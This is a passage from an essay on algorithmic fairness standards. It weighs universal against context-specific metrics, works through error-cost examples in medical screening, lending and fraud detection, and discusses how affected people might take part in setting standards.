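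The minimum could instead limit how local decision-makers value people. The philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, argue that fairness requires decision-makers to care equally about each group. A town could then decide that detaining a harmless person is ten times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, or only twice as bad, but it would have to use the same ratio for Black and white defendants. This rule would let a tool use race to correct an overestimate of risk. But it would be harder to enforce than a ban on certain inputs, because an auditor can't infer a town's values directly from its error rates.

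A minimum standard may also have to cover accuracy. Software that selected 10% of all applicants at random would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, and a town that checked only for gaps between groups would have to approve it. Hellman doubts that people have a right to the most accurate test available, but a minimum standard could require only that a tool perform better than chance.

Evaluators who examine one use of AI at a time will miss some harms. The encyclopedia describes a bank whose model rejects a reliable applicant named Jamila because its data happen to include several borrowers with that name who defaulted. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue that such arbitrary decisions become a moral concern when they shut people out of important opportunities on a wide scale. If every lender uses the same tool, Jamila can't borrow anywhere. Each lender could still pass its own local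 test, so someone has to look across lenders to detect the problem.

### Principle, metric, tolerance and procedure

A standard can be universal in at least four senses. A universal *principle* states what people owe one another, for example that mistakes about members of different groups matter equally. A universal *metric* uses the same formula for every system. A universal *tolerance* sets the same maximum gap between groups for every system. A universal *procedure* prescribes the steps of an evaluation, such as choosing the metric before the test and publishing the results for each group.

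| Argument | Principle | Metric | Tolerance | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedden's coins | no | calibration at most | no | no |
| Equal moral status | yes | no, unless one metric suits every use | no | no |
| Accountability | no | one per use is enough | one per use is enough | yes |
| A minimum | yes, as a limit | no | a lower limit on accuracy, perhaps | yes, to detect exclusion across uses |

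Two cities could accept the same principle and follow the same procedure but choose different metrics for welfare and policing. They could also use the same metric for both but tolerate a 5-point gap in who receives a reminder letter and only a 1-point gap in who goes to jail. Of the four levels, requiring the same tolerance everywhere has the weakest support, because the harm from a 5-point gap depends on what happens to the people affected.

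## Arguments for a standard specific to each setting

A false alarm from a diabetes test and a false accusation of fraud are both false positives, but they affect people very differently. Such differences are the usual argument for a separate fairness standard in each setting. How strongly they support separate standards depends on what we mean when we say that fairness varies with context.

### Three claims about context

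The phrase covers at least three claims:

- *Application*: a single principle holds everywhere, but it requires different metrics in different settings because the facts differ.
- *Pluralism*: different goods call for different principles. Medical care, for example, should go to the people who need it most, and jobs to the people who would do them best.
- *Conventionalism*: whatever a community holds to be fair is fair in that community.

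Application and pluralism do not imply conventionalism. Suppose the people of a town come to believe that a missed illness matters less in women than in men, and nothing else changes. The women whose illness the local hospital misses are as sick as before, so someone who accepts only application has no reason to change the hospital's metric. Neither does a pluralist, who still thinks medical care should follow need. Only a conventionalist must conclude that the hospital may now miss more women.

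Conventionalism doesn't imply that standards vary, either. If every community happened to hold the same view of fairness, a conventionalist would endorse one standard for the whole world.

### Walzer and Elster

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) is the best-known defense of pluralism. As the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin summarized it in *The New York Review of Books* (1983), Walzer argues that each kind of good belongs to a sphere with its own principle of distribution. In Walzer's interpretation, Americans think that medicine should be distributed by need, punishment by desert and places in higher education by talent. He also argues that success in one sphere must not bring domination in another. He thinks George Pullman, a manufacturer of railway cars, abused his success in the market by building a town around his factory and trying to control his workers' lives there.

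Walzer derives his pluralism, the view that different goods should be distributed by different principles, from conventionalism, the view that those principles depend on a society's shared understandings. In a letter replying to Dworkin, he wrote that who should get a good depends on what it means to the people who create and use it, not on its abstract character. The ancient Greeks provided free public drama but did little for the poor, and Walzer saw no reason why principles suited to Americans should also suit ancient Babylonians. But a person can accept pluralism without conventionalism by holding that medicine should go to those who need it in every society, including societies that sell it to the highest bidder.

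Jon Elster's *Local Justice* takes a more empirical approach, examining how institutions choose patients for transplants, workers for layoffs and men for the army. In a review of the book, the economist Alvin Roth (1993) reports that Elster distinguishes between selection, admission and placement. In selection, an institution ranks people and hands out a scarce good from the top down until none is left. In admission, everyone who passes a threshold gets the good, as with the right to vote. Placement matches people to units of a good that differ from one another. The criteria include need, merit and seniority, and Elster found no concise set of principles behind them all. His cases show that institutions use different principles, but they do not show that institutions should.

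Elster's distinction between selection and admission does matter for choosing a metric. If P people need a good and an institution has k places, all of which it fills, then

FN = P − k + FP

In a selection task with 50 places and 80 people in need, 30 people miss out even if the institution makes no mistakes, and each place given to someone who doesn't need it means one more person in need misses out. In an admission task, accepting someone by mistake doesn't take a place from anyone who qualifies. A standard designed for admission would therefore understate the harm of false positives in selection.

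Roth also describes how a rule can stop suiting the setting it was written for. US transplant rules gave patients priority for time spent on the waiting list, so some doctors listed unborn fetuses to start their waiting time early. This changed who received organs, and the transplant authorities revised the rules.

### The portability trap

A fairness solution designed for one social setting can be misleading or harmful in another. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the failure to recognize this the portability trap. Programmers learn early to write reusable code, and to them, predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee can look like the same task because each sorts people into two groups. Selbst and colleagues observe that many fairness researchers have kept this habit and build methods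 that enforce one definition of fairness on any classifier.

Every fairness method relies on assumptions that may hold in one setting and not in another. Some methods assume that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter, while others assume that the groups are basically alike, so that differences in the data reflect bias. Equalizing selection rates makes sense if the groups are alike, but if the data are accurate and the groups differ, it overrides real differences between people. Loan repayment records may be fairly accurate, but arrest records for minor drug offenses are not.

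Another reason is that people in different places act differently on the same predictions. A risk tool might wrongly flag 20% of harmless defendants in each of two groups. In one county, judges detain everyone the tool flags. In the next, they release half of the harmless defendants it flags in group A but none in group B. A harmless defendant in the second county then has a 10% chance of detention in group A and a 20% chance in group B, even though the tool's false positive rate is the same for both groups. Selbst and colleagues note that fairness concerns may differ too much for a system to transfer well even between two courts.

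Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they do not measure how often a transferred method fails. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) offers some evidence from practice, citing research in which practitioners found it hard to adapt general fairness toolkits, such as AIF360 and Fairlearn, to their own systems. The difficulty could come from awkward software as much as from differences between settings. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) includes a chart for choosing a metric by context, but cautions that it may be too prescriptive in some cases.

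The portability trap supports applying fairness standards differently in each setting, because what fairness requires depends partly on local data and on what local officials do with predictions. Selbst and colleagues also think that communities should be free to define their norms together. This is a claim about who has the authority to set norms, and one can accept it without believing that whatever a community chooses is fair.

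### Who bears each error

Selbst and colleagues suggest choosing between conflicting metrics by looking at the consequences of each kind of mistake. When software screens résumés, a false negative can end a candidate's chances, while a false positive makes a little extra work for the employer. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone locked up.

This approach can extend to other uses through the principle that people exposed to a serious mistake should face the same risk of it, whatever their group. In the table, a positive prediction always means the system has found a problem.

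| | Medical screening | Lending | Fraud investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction | The patient has the disease | The applicant will default | The claim is fraudulent |
| Effect of a false positive | A healthy patient has an unnecessary follow-up test | An applicant who would have repaid gets no loan | An honest claimant faces an investigation |
| Effect of a false negative | A sick patient goes without treatment | The lender loses money and the borrower has a debt she can't repay | The public pays a false claim |
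| People exposed to a serious mistake | The sick | Those who would repay and those who would default | The honest |
| Metric favored | Equal true positive rates | Equalized odds | Equal false positive rates |

In screening, both false positives and false negatives affect patients. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes how false positives from a tool that predicts diabetes waste resources and may lead clinicians to ignore warnings, while false negatives leave people without preventive care. If the follow-up test is cheap and safe, missing a sick patient is usually worse than a false alarm. Only sick people can be missed, so they should have the same chance of detection in each group.

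In lending, an applicant who would have repaid can be denied a loan and lose the chance to buy a home, and one who would default can end up worse off for having received the loan. Equalized odds requires the rates of both errors to be equal across groups. If the lender bears nearly all the cost of defaults, the case for equalizing the second error rate is weaker, and it may be enough to equalize false positive rates, meaning the share of applicants who would have repaid but are predicted to default. This is the same condition as Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity in lending, which counts repayment as the positive outcome.

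The harms are spread differently in fraud investigation. A missed fraud costs the public money, but each taxpayer loses very little. A false positive harms one honest person, who may have to find documents, wait for payments or appeal. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that an automated system can cut an agency's administrative costs by shifting burdens like these to welfare recipients. Honest people should therefore face the same risk of investigation whichever group they belong to.

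The same results can meet the fairness standard for one setting and fail the standard for another. Suppose that two groups have 1,000 people each, and that 100 people in group A and 40 in group B have the problem a tool looks for. The tool finds 80% of them in each group, but half of the people it flags are false alarms, so it wrongly flags 80 people in A and 32 in B. The false positive rates are 80 / 900 = 8.9% and 32 / 960 = 3.3%. These results satisfy the metric favored for screening, but a fraud detector with the same results fails, because honest people in group A are 2.7 times as likely to face an investigation as honest people in group B.

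None of these metrics suits every use within an industry. If a positive medical test leads to surgery, false positives are serious as well as false negatives. Unequal false positive rates in fraud detection matter less if an investigation is only a letter asking for a missing receipt.

The settings also differ in what an evaluator can measure. A fraud office finds out which of the people it investigated were honest. It doesn't know how many frauds it missed, but ignoring them in the example would lower group A's false positive rate only from 8.9% to 8.7%. But a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't count its false positives unless it lends to some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

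### Predicting cost instead of need

All of these comparisons assume that the system predicts the right thing, which a widely used US health-care algorithm did not. Hospitals used it to choose patients for programs that give people with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

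At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how sick the patient would be. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because access to care was unequal. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more.

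Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer choice of patients. They compared white patients above the cutoff with Black patients below it, and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is an estimate of what the share would be if equally sick patients had equal access, not the result of training a new model.

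According to Chicago Booth, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health, and this change reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

A standard fairness test could easily have missed the problem. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. With R as the risk score, C as cost and H as ill health, an evaluator could find that

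E(C | R, Black) = E(C | R, white)

and conclude that the scores meant the same thing for both groups, even though

E(H | R, Black) > E(H | R, white)

The same thing can happen with yes-or-no predictions. In the following invented example, an algorithm predicts perfectly which patients will have high costs, and half of the sick patients in group B have low costs because they can't get care.

| | Group A | Group B |
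|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with high costs | 20 | 20 |
| Patients who are sick | 20 | 40 |
| Patients selected | 20 | 20 |
| True positive rate, with cost as the truth | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, with sickness as the truth | 100% | 50% |

The algorithm satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity when measured against cost, but it fails to select half of the sick people in group B. Measuring it against sickness instead isn't enough if the evaluator chooses the wrong metric. Predictive parity still holds, because everyone selected in either group is sick, and only the true positive rate reveals the problem.

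Someone has to know how a particular health system works to realize that cost is a poor measure of need there. This supports choosing the target separately for each setting. But the remedy can be a universal procedure. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that in every consequential audit, auditors ask who chose the AI system's objective, what proxies it relies on and why those proxies represent the real goal. They argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen the objective may simply certify an unequal policy.

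### Which groups to compare

Evaluators also need local knowledge to decide whom to compare. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health-care AI published between 2020 and 2024. Many used more than one kind of group.

| Basis for the groups | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
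| Demographic | 66 (90%) | sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%), age (36%) |
| Socioeconomic | 14 (19%) | insurance, income, education |
| Clinical | 10 (14%) | other diseases, tumor size |
| Hospital or equipment | 4 (5%) | brand of scanner, location of the hospital |

Mahamadou and colleagues asked patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford Health Care who might be harmed by three AI tools. One tool identifies unnecessary laboratory tests, another detects a rare heart condition and the third predicts which patients will return to the hospital. The interviews yielded six at-risk groups for the first tool, one for the second and four for the third, mostly defined by clinical or socioeconomic traits. These risks are only suspected and still need investigation, because the interviews did not measure gaps in the tools' performance, but they suggest that even a single hospital needs to compare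 different groups for different tools.

The groups relevant to fairness vary between countries. Mahamadou and colleagues point to caste in South Asia, and to language and the urban-rural divide in Africa, as differences that US frameworks leave out. A bank in India that used an American checklist might find equal error rates for men and women and never discover that it rejected creditworthy applicants from lower castes more often than other creditworthy applicants.

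A standard that lacks the right comparison group can produce both false alarms and missed warnings. Danish hospitals judge the size of every fetus against growth charts based on Scandinavian data. Chakradeo and colleagues explain that women of Southeast Asian descent tend to have smaller fetuses. A healthy fetus may therefore look too small, which leads to extra monitoring and worry. A fetus that is large for this group may look normal, so its mother may not be referred for diabetes screening even though she has a higher risk of the disease.

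A universal rule to report error rates by ethnicity would expose such problems, but would be much easier to follow in the United States than in Denmark. American hospitals routinely record race and ethnicity, while Danish law prohibits or tightly restricts collecting them. Where the data exist, the categories may not match. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a review that found 14 schemes for classifying race in 60 papers on fairness.

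All this is compatible with one principle, such as a duty to check every group that the system might disadvantage, even though the list of groups varies by setting.

### Where one context ends

If each context needs its own standard, someone has to say where one context ends and the next begins. The context might be medicine, diabetes screening, or diabetes screening at a particular clinic. Dworkin raised a version of this problem in a review that accused Walzer of tacitly assuming a limited number of spheres whose principles are the same in every society.

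Walzer denied this in his letter. He wrote that spheres have no preordained form, that they can change, and that one has to discover them by studying and interpreting a society's practices. Dworkin replied by asking what would make one interpretation better than another. The United States pays for some medical care for the poor but lets the rich buy better care. One could read this as a commitment to need that Americans haven't fully honored, as a commitment to the market with some exceptions, or as a deliberate compromise. If Walzer prefers the first reading because it is more just, he relies on an idea of justice that doesn't come from convention. Dworkin added that people who share a moral tradition in the abstract may still disagree about specifics. American liberals and religious conservatives, for example, agree that the state must act justly but not on what justice requires, and their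 shared tradition can't settle that disagreement. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, likewise objected that Walzer offers no clear method for resolving such conflicts.

Someone who accepts only application has an easier answer, because the principle determines which differences matter. Two uses can share a standard if the same people bear the same errors, the recorded outcome is an equally good measure of what matters and the same groups are at risk. Two diabetes clinics with the same follow-up test may be able to share one, while two clinics in the same hospital may not. Borderline cases remain because the harm from an error can change gradually from one use to the next. General-purpose language models are harder still, because people use them for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

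Narrow contexts also make it harder to measure whether a tool meets a standard. If a clinic sees 40 sick patients from one group and its tool detects 80% of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points in either direction. With 4,000 such patients, it is about 1 point. If the clinic with 40 patients set its own standard with a 5-point tolerance, it could not tell whether it met that standard. Clinics where the relevant facts are the same can pool their results, which is a practical reason to define contexts as broadly as those facts allow.

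### When local norms are unjust

The other main objection is that a community's norms may themselves be unfair. Dworkin took Walzer's position to imply that a caste system is just in a society whose traditions accept it. In a letter, Walzer called this a very partial account of his position but did not answer the objection. On the view Dworkin attributed to him, lending software that refused creditworthy members of lower castes could be fair if it reflected shared beliefs about caste.

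Walzer replies that critics can find the principles they need inside their own society. They can complain, for instance, that the wealthy buy public offices that should go to the talented, or that punishment falls on the poor instead of the guilty. Where people from radically different traditions live together, he wants them to negotiate a settlement rather than let one side impose its own. Dworkin had already argued in his review that a theory built on shared understandings leaves too little room for criticism. He objected that people who disagree have no shared understanding to appeal to, and that our political life includes the belief that "justice is our critic not our mirror".

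The objection has much less force against application and pluralism. Neither makes local opinion the source of fairness, so both are compatible with a minimum standard that no community may override. Both can still treat local opinion as important evidence. For example, residents may know that a fraud investigation brings lasting shame in their town, which is a reason to give false positives more weight there. If they also believe that some claimants deserve the shame because of their caste, that belief should not affect the weighting.

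Local norms can also do harm without any ill will. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, Danish clinicians know that fetal size varies with ethnicity, but the prevailing approach is to "treat all mothers equally" and use the same chart for everyone. A critic following Walzer could argue that equal treatment, properly understood, means an equally accurate chart for each mother. Dworkin would ask why that is the proper understanding. The most convincing answer is that the current chart puts some women at greater risk of undetected diabetes, which would be a reason to change it whatever Danes believed about equality.

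## Arguments for giving affected people a say

A hospital's experts could set a standard specific to diabetes screening without asking patients, so arguments for context-specific standards don't justify participation on their own. The usual reasons for letting patients, defendants or welfare claimants help set standards are that they know things experts don't, that they have a right to influence decisions about them, and that they will more readily accept a system they helped to shape.

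### What affected people know

The argument from knowledge runs as follows:

1. Which fairness standard suits a system depends partly on what its errors do to people and which groups are at risk.
2. Affected people know some of this from experience, and experts often don't.
3. Experts will miss much of it unless they ask.
4. Therefore, a standard chosen with affected people's help is likely to be better than one chosen without it.

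*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) gives an example from Denver, where planners were working on Model Cities, a federal program for poor neighborhoods. Local shopkeepers overcharged, so the planners assumed that residents needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare check. The two sides agreed to create new credit institutions instead of offering consumer education.

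The planners might have learned the same thing by sending a researcher to the shops. The argument from knowledge supports consulting affected people, but it doesn't show that those people should decide, and it no longer applies once the experts have learned what they need.

Some unfairness is also invisible to the people it harms. A Black patient just below the cutoff of the US health-care algorithm knew how sick she was, but not how sick white patients with the same score were. Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare medical records to find that gap. But she could have told an evaluator what it was like to go without extra care, which medical records could not show.

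### The all-affected principle

A second argument doesn't depend on whether participation leads to a better standard:

1. People should be able to influence decisions that affect their important interests.
2. The choice of a fairness standard affects who bears a system's errors, which can cost people their liberty, income or health.
3. Therefore, the people exposed to those errors should be able to influence the choice.

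Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law that what touches all alike needs the approval of all. Its modern form comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in it. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw difficulties. People who pay more tax might claim a larger say, and a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

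The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a counterexample to the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. If four men propose to a woman, her decision deeply affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, responds by restricting the principle to organizations, so that people should be able to influence an organization if its decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests. This version doesn't apply to the woman's decision, but it covers companies and public agencies as well as legislatures.

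The all-subjected principle, a narrower alternative to the all-affected principle, gives a say only to people who are subject to an authority's commands. That includes a defendant awaiting a bail decision but probably not a loan applicant, because a bank can't make laws. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle. The choice matters for pretrial detention because the all-affected principle also includes possible victims of crime, who may fear different errors than defendants do.

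*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments from the principle don't properly specify what is wrong with being affected. The paper targets the case for global democracy, but its objection also applies to employers. A hiring decision may deeply affect a rejected applicant without giving her any right to vote on whom the company hires. She has a more plausible claim to a say in the rule the company uses to judge all applicants.

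Even people who accept the principle disagree about how much influence it requires. Fung and Gray list voting, speaking at a council meeting and protesting as forms of influence, but they also include a passive form, in which the law obliges decision-makers to consider the effects on people's interests. If passive influence is enough, a panel of experts with a duty to study claimants' interests could satisfy the principle without any claimant taking part. Fung allows for passive influence, but he also regards exercising influence as an important part of personal autonomy, which is a reason to want more than a careful review by someone else.

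### Acceptance

Institutions often have a more practical motive for inviting participation. People may accept decisions more readily when they helped make them, and systems may work better when people accept them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that designers have used participatory methods when they expected the public to resist a product, and that international development agencies have used them to overcome local opposition.

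This argument can succeed even when the standard is bad. Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six playgrounds for small children in a neighborhood that was half Black and half white. The city proposed four for the white district and two for the Black district. When several Black representatives pointed this out, an official gave a long technical explanation about land costs, which most residents did not understand. The residents then endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that the budget allowed a more equal one.

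An official could get people to accept a standard by giving a presentation on false positive rates. Their acceptance is evidence that the standard is fair only if they understood the alternatives and could have rejected it.

### Who is affected before the system exists

Before a city builds a fraud detector, nobody knows which honest claimants it will flag, and the answer depends partly on the standard that participants choose. The political philosopher Robert Goodin raised the general problem in 2007. As Fung recounts, Goodin argued that whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who decides. He concluded that the all-affected principle must include everyone a decision might possibly affect, and so give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but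 argues that the principle then can't settle who should take part in which decision, which was its original purpose.

Fung would instead adjust the boundaries over time. If one town starts building power plants that pollute the next, people in the second town gain a claim to influence. The political theorist Frederick Whelan objected that this would require a different set of voters for every decision. Fung agrees, but replies that people already take part in school councils, labor unions and local boards, each with its own members.

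A city could follow this approach by starting with current claimants and later adding people whom a trial wrongly flagged. By then, however, it would already have chosen its data and objective, and it might have investigated some of the people it was now inviting. It would be simpler to count everyone at risk of an error as affected. Every welfare claimant runs some risk of a false accusation under any of the metrics, so the city can identify most of the group before it knows who will be wrongly accused. A developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable list of the people its errors could affect.

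Knowing who is affected doesn't ensure that they take part. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, observe that participatory projects typically leave out the very worst-off, including people with low literacy, little free time or no links to the right networks. Arnstein cites a 1968 government study that found a similar pattern in the Model Cities program. Participants mostly came from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement to a plan was little evidence of what the unemployed, the young or the poorest residents thought of it.

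### Lowered expectations

People who have lived with injustice may ask for very little. Surveys in poor American neighborhoods in the 1960s repeatedly found that mothers most wanted safe places for small children to play. According to Arnstein, most of the women didn't know their options and assumed they might get something useful if they asked for something small. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower.

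These women may have wanted more all along. A harder case is someone whose sense of what is acceptable has changed. A claimant whom the city investigates every year may come to see false accusations as normal, and may accept a false positive rate that would outrage people who have never been investigated.

Organizers can correct the mothers' mistake by explaining the options, but the claimant's case is harder. If they discount her opinion because injustice has shaped it, they take over the decision that participation was supposed to give her. They could instead show her how often other public agencies wrongly accuse people, and give her time and an independent adviser. A minimum standard could also protect her if she still asked for too little.

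Experts get used to existing practice too, as Danish clinicians did with their single growth chart, so leaving the choice to them doesn't avoid the problem.

### When the majority benefits from unfairness

Suppose a city has 1,000 honest welfare claimants, 200 in group A and 800 in group B. Its fraud detector wrongly flags 9% of the honest claimants in A and 3% in B. The city could make the rate 4% in both groups by using a separate cutoff for each. If every honest claimant votes for the option that is safer for them, the change loses 800 to 200, even though it would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged from 42 to 40.

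In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. For example, a change might lower a risk by 5 percentage points for each of the 200 people in group A and raise it by 1 point for each of the 800 people in group B. Weighted by these stakes, the vote is 1,000 to 800 in favor of the change.

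But if the city had 100 honest claimants in A and 900 in B, the same change would lose by 900 to 500. It would also raise the number of people wrongly flagged from 36 to 40. When people vote in their own interest and a false accusation is equally bad for everyone, weighting votes by stakes always favors the option with fewer false accusations in total. Equality between the groups affects the result only if voters care about it.

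Some voters in B might care about it, especially if they heard from people in A whom the city had wrongly accused. A more reliable protection is to set a minimum standard before the vote, such as a maximum gap in false positive rates, although this returns part of the decision to whoever sets the standard. Votes among three or more metrics can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to minorities, because a majority can prefer the first metric to the second, another majority the second to the third, and another the third to the first.

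### Arnstein's ladder

Officials can also use consultation as cover for a decision they have already made. Arnstein reproduces a 1968 French student poster that conjugates the verb "participate", starting with "I participate" and "you participate", but ends with "they profit". As a former adviser on citizen participation to the Model Cities program, she had seen many committees with no power. She ranked participation on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result.

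| Degree of control | Arnstein's rungs | What it could mean for a city's fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1. Manipulation, 2. Therapy | The city puts claimants on a committee to win their support, or sends those who complain to a course on managing stress |
| Informing | 3. Informing | The city announces which metric it has chosen |
| Consulting | 4. Consultation, 5. Placation | The city surveys claimants or gives a few of them seats on an advisory board, then decides alone |
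| Sharing control | 6. Partnership | The city and claimants negotiate the metric and tolerance, and neither can change the rules alone |
| Ceding control | 7. Delegated power, 8. Citizen control | Claimants hold most of the seats on the board that sets the standard, or run the evaluation themselves |

Arnstein classes rungs 3 to 5 as tokenism if participation stops there, because citizens can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials told 300 residents that the meeting was an example of participation in planning. They asked for a show of hands on proposals such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favored motherhood. The residents later demanded control and won 11 of the 21 seats on the program's board. Their neighborhood corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant to hire its own staff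 and consultants.

Arnstein counted only about 15 cities, out of the first 75 in the program, that shared power with residents to a significant degree. All but one did so because angry residents demanded it.

How much power an evaluation needs to give affected people depends on the reason for including them. Denver's planners learned about the shopkeepers through consultation alone, so consultation may be enough when the aim is to gather knowledge, provided officials listen. If claimants have a right to influence the standard, they need at least enough power that the city cannot ignore them. For an agency that wants only acceptance, manipulation is enough if it works.

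A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder of participation isn't necessarily fairer. Arnstein acknowledges that neither citizens nor officials are a uniform group, so a board run by claimants could neglect a minority among them. She also takes seriously the objections that community control can cost more, work less efficiently and let new opportunists exploit the poor.

### Token participation in AI

Sloane and colleagues warn that machine learning is repeating this history, and call the result "participation-washing". Many people already help build AI without any say over it, for example by labeling images or solving the picture puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognize this as work, ask for consent and offer pay. They also criticize short consultations, which can become performances when a city requires a workshop before it will approve a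 project. They argue that "participation as justice" requires long-term partnerships that benefit everyone, and doubt that companies can achieve this while profit drives their products.

Part of the problem is that a software company earns more if it can sell the same product in many places without repeating the work. Suppose welfare claimants in one city help a vendor choose a fairness metric, and the vendor then sells the tool to 50 other cities. The vendor can truthfully advertise that claimants helped choose the metric, but claimants in the other 50 cities had no say.

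Birhane and colleagues show that even a project run by its participants can end up serving others. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined an online community that works on machine translation for African languages. They had no fixed roles, voted on meeting agendas and produced benchmarks covering 39 languages. But companies with more data and computing power could use the results to improve their own products, with little benefit to the languages' speakers. Running a project is therefore less useful to participants if they can't control how others use its results.

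### The power to refuse a system

Claimants who can choose only the fairness metric may be able to make a fraud detector's errors more equal, but they can't tell the city not to use it. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before deployment. In *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), participation as justice similarly means that communities help decide whether and how to build a model.

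Refusal is easiest for people who control something the developer needs. Over 10 days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. Birhane and colleagues report that the community kept the recordings from outside companies and insisted that Māori people should build any such tools and be the first to benefit from them. A welfare claimant has no similar leverage, because a city can make screening a condition of receiving benefits.

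The law can give affected people the power to block a decision. In *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, Jauhar, Parthasarathy and colleagues cite an Indian statute that requires the consent of 80% of affected families for some acquisitions of land for private companies. If a city applied the same threshold to its fraud detector, just over a fifth of claimants could block it by refusing consent, whereas the majority could overrule them in an ordinary vote.

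But a veto also affects other people. If claimants reject a fraud detector, caseworkers will still choose whom to investigate, and they may choose less fairly than the detector would. Taxpayers also have an interest in whether the detector is used, just as patients have an interest in a medical tool that would find their illness. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation is not the best way to settle questions that belong to democratic institutions, particularly where the state uses coercion, and that participatory exercises run by private companies can't replace democratic politics. An elected council therefore has its own claim to decide whether the city should use a fraud detector.

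The all-affected principle supports giving claimants and the other people affected a say in that decision. Giving claimants alone a veto needs a further reason, such as a threat to their basic rights.

Affected people can also have powers short of a veto. In Philadelphia's Model Cities program, the residents' organization held 5 of the 11 seats on the policy committee. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences, although the council made the final decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise the city on its welfare model.

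### Representatives for decision subjects

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), a policy memo by Anna Lenhart, proposes a permanent role for affected people in US government decisions about AI. A decision subject is a person a decision applies to, such as a job applicant or a tenant seeking a housing voucher. The memo bases the role on the Patient Representative Program of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew out of demands by patients during the AIDS epidemic. The FDA recruits and trains patients to advise it on drug trial design, the outcomes trials should measure, the balance of risks and benefits, and product labels. In AI, the equivalent of choosing a trial's outcomes would be choosing the metrics that matter most.

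Lenhart makes three recommendations. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, should consult decision subjects when it identifies risks, tests systems before purchase and monitors their performance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology should involve them in drafting standards for particular uses, such as hiring or education. Congress should write a similar role for decision subjects into new AI laws, using wording based on a 2012 law about the FDA.

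Under the proposal, agencies would recruit separately for each use, which partly settles who counts as affected. For hiring software, they could find job seekers through public job centers and libraries. For educational software, they could recruit students, parents and teachers, especially from poorer school districts. However, the definition leaves out people affected by a decision about someone else, such as a defendant's children or a possible victim of crime.

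Training would help representatives who have come to expect little or who feel intimidated by technical discussion. They would learn how the agency works, why their views matter and how to take part as equals with experts from universities and industry. Similar preparation might have helped the residents in Providence question the official's figures. Lenhart's draft law also favors people with little or no financial interest in AI companies, which would make it harder for a vendor to fill the role with its supporters.

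The program would do less to protect minorities. Agencies could recruit from groups that have faced discrimination, but they wouldn't have to adopt a standard those groups needed. Lenhart accepts that a few people can't fully represent a whole community. The FDA has only a few hundred patient representatives, and relies on their contacts with other patients to bring in a wider range of experience.

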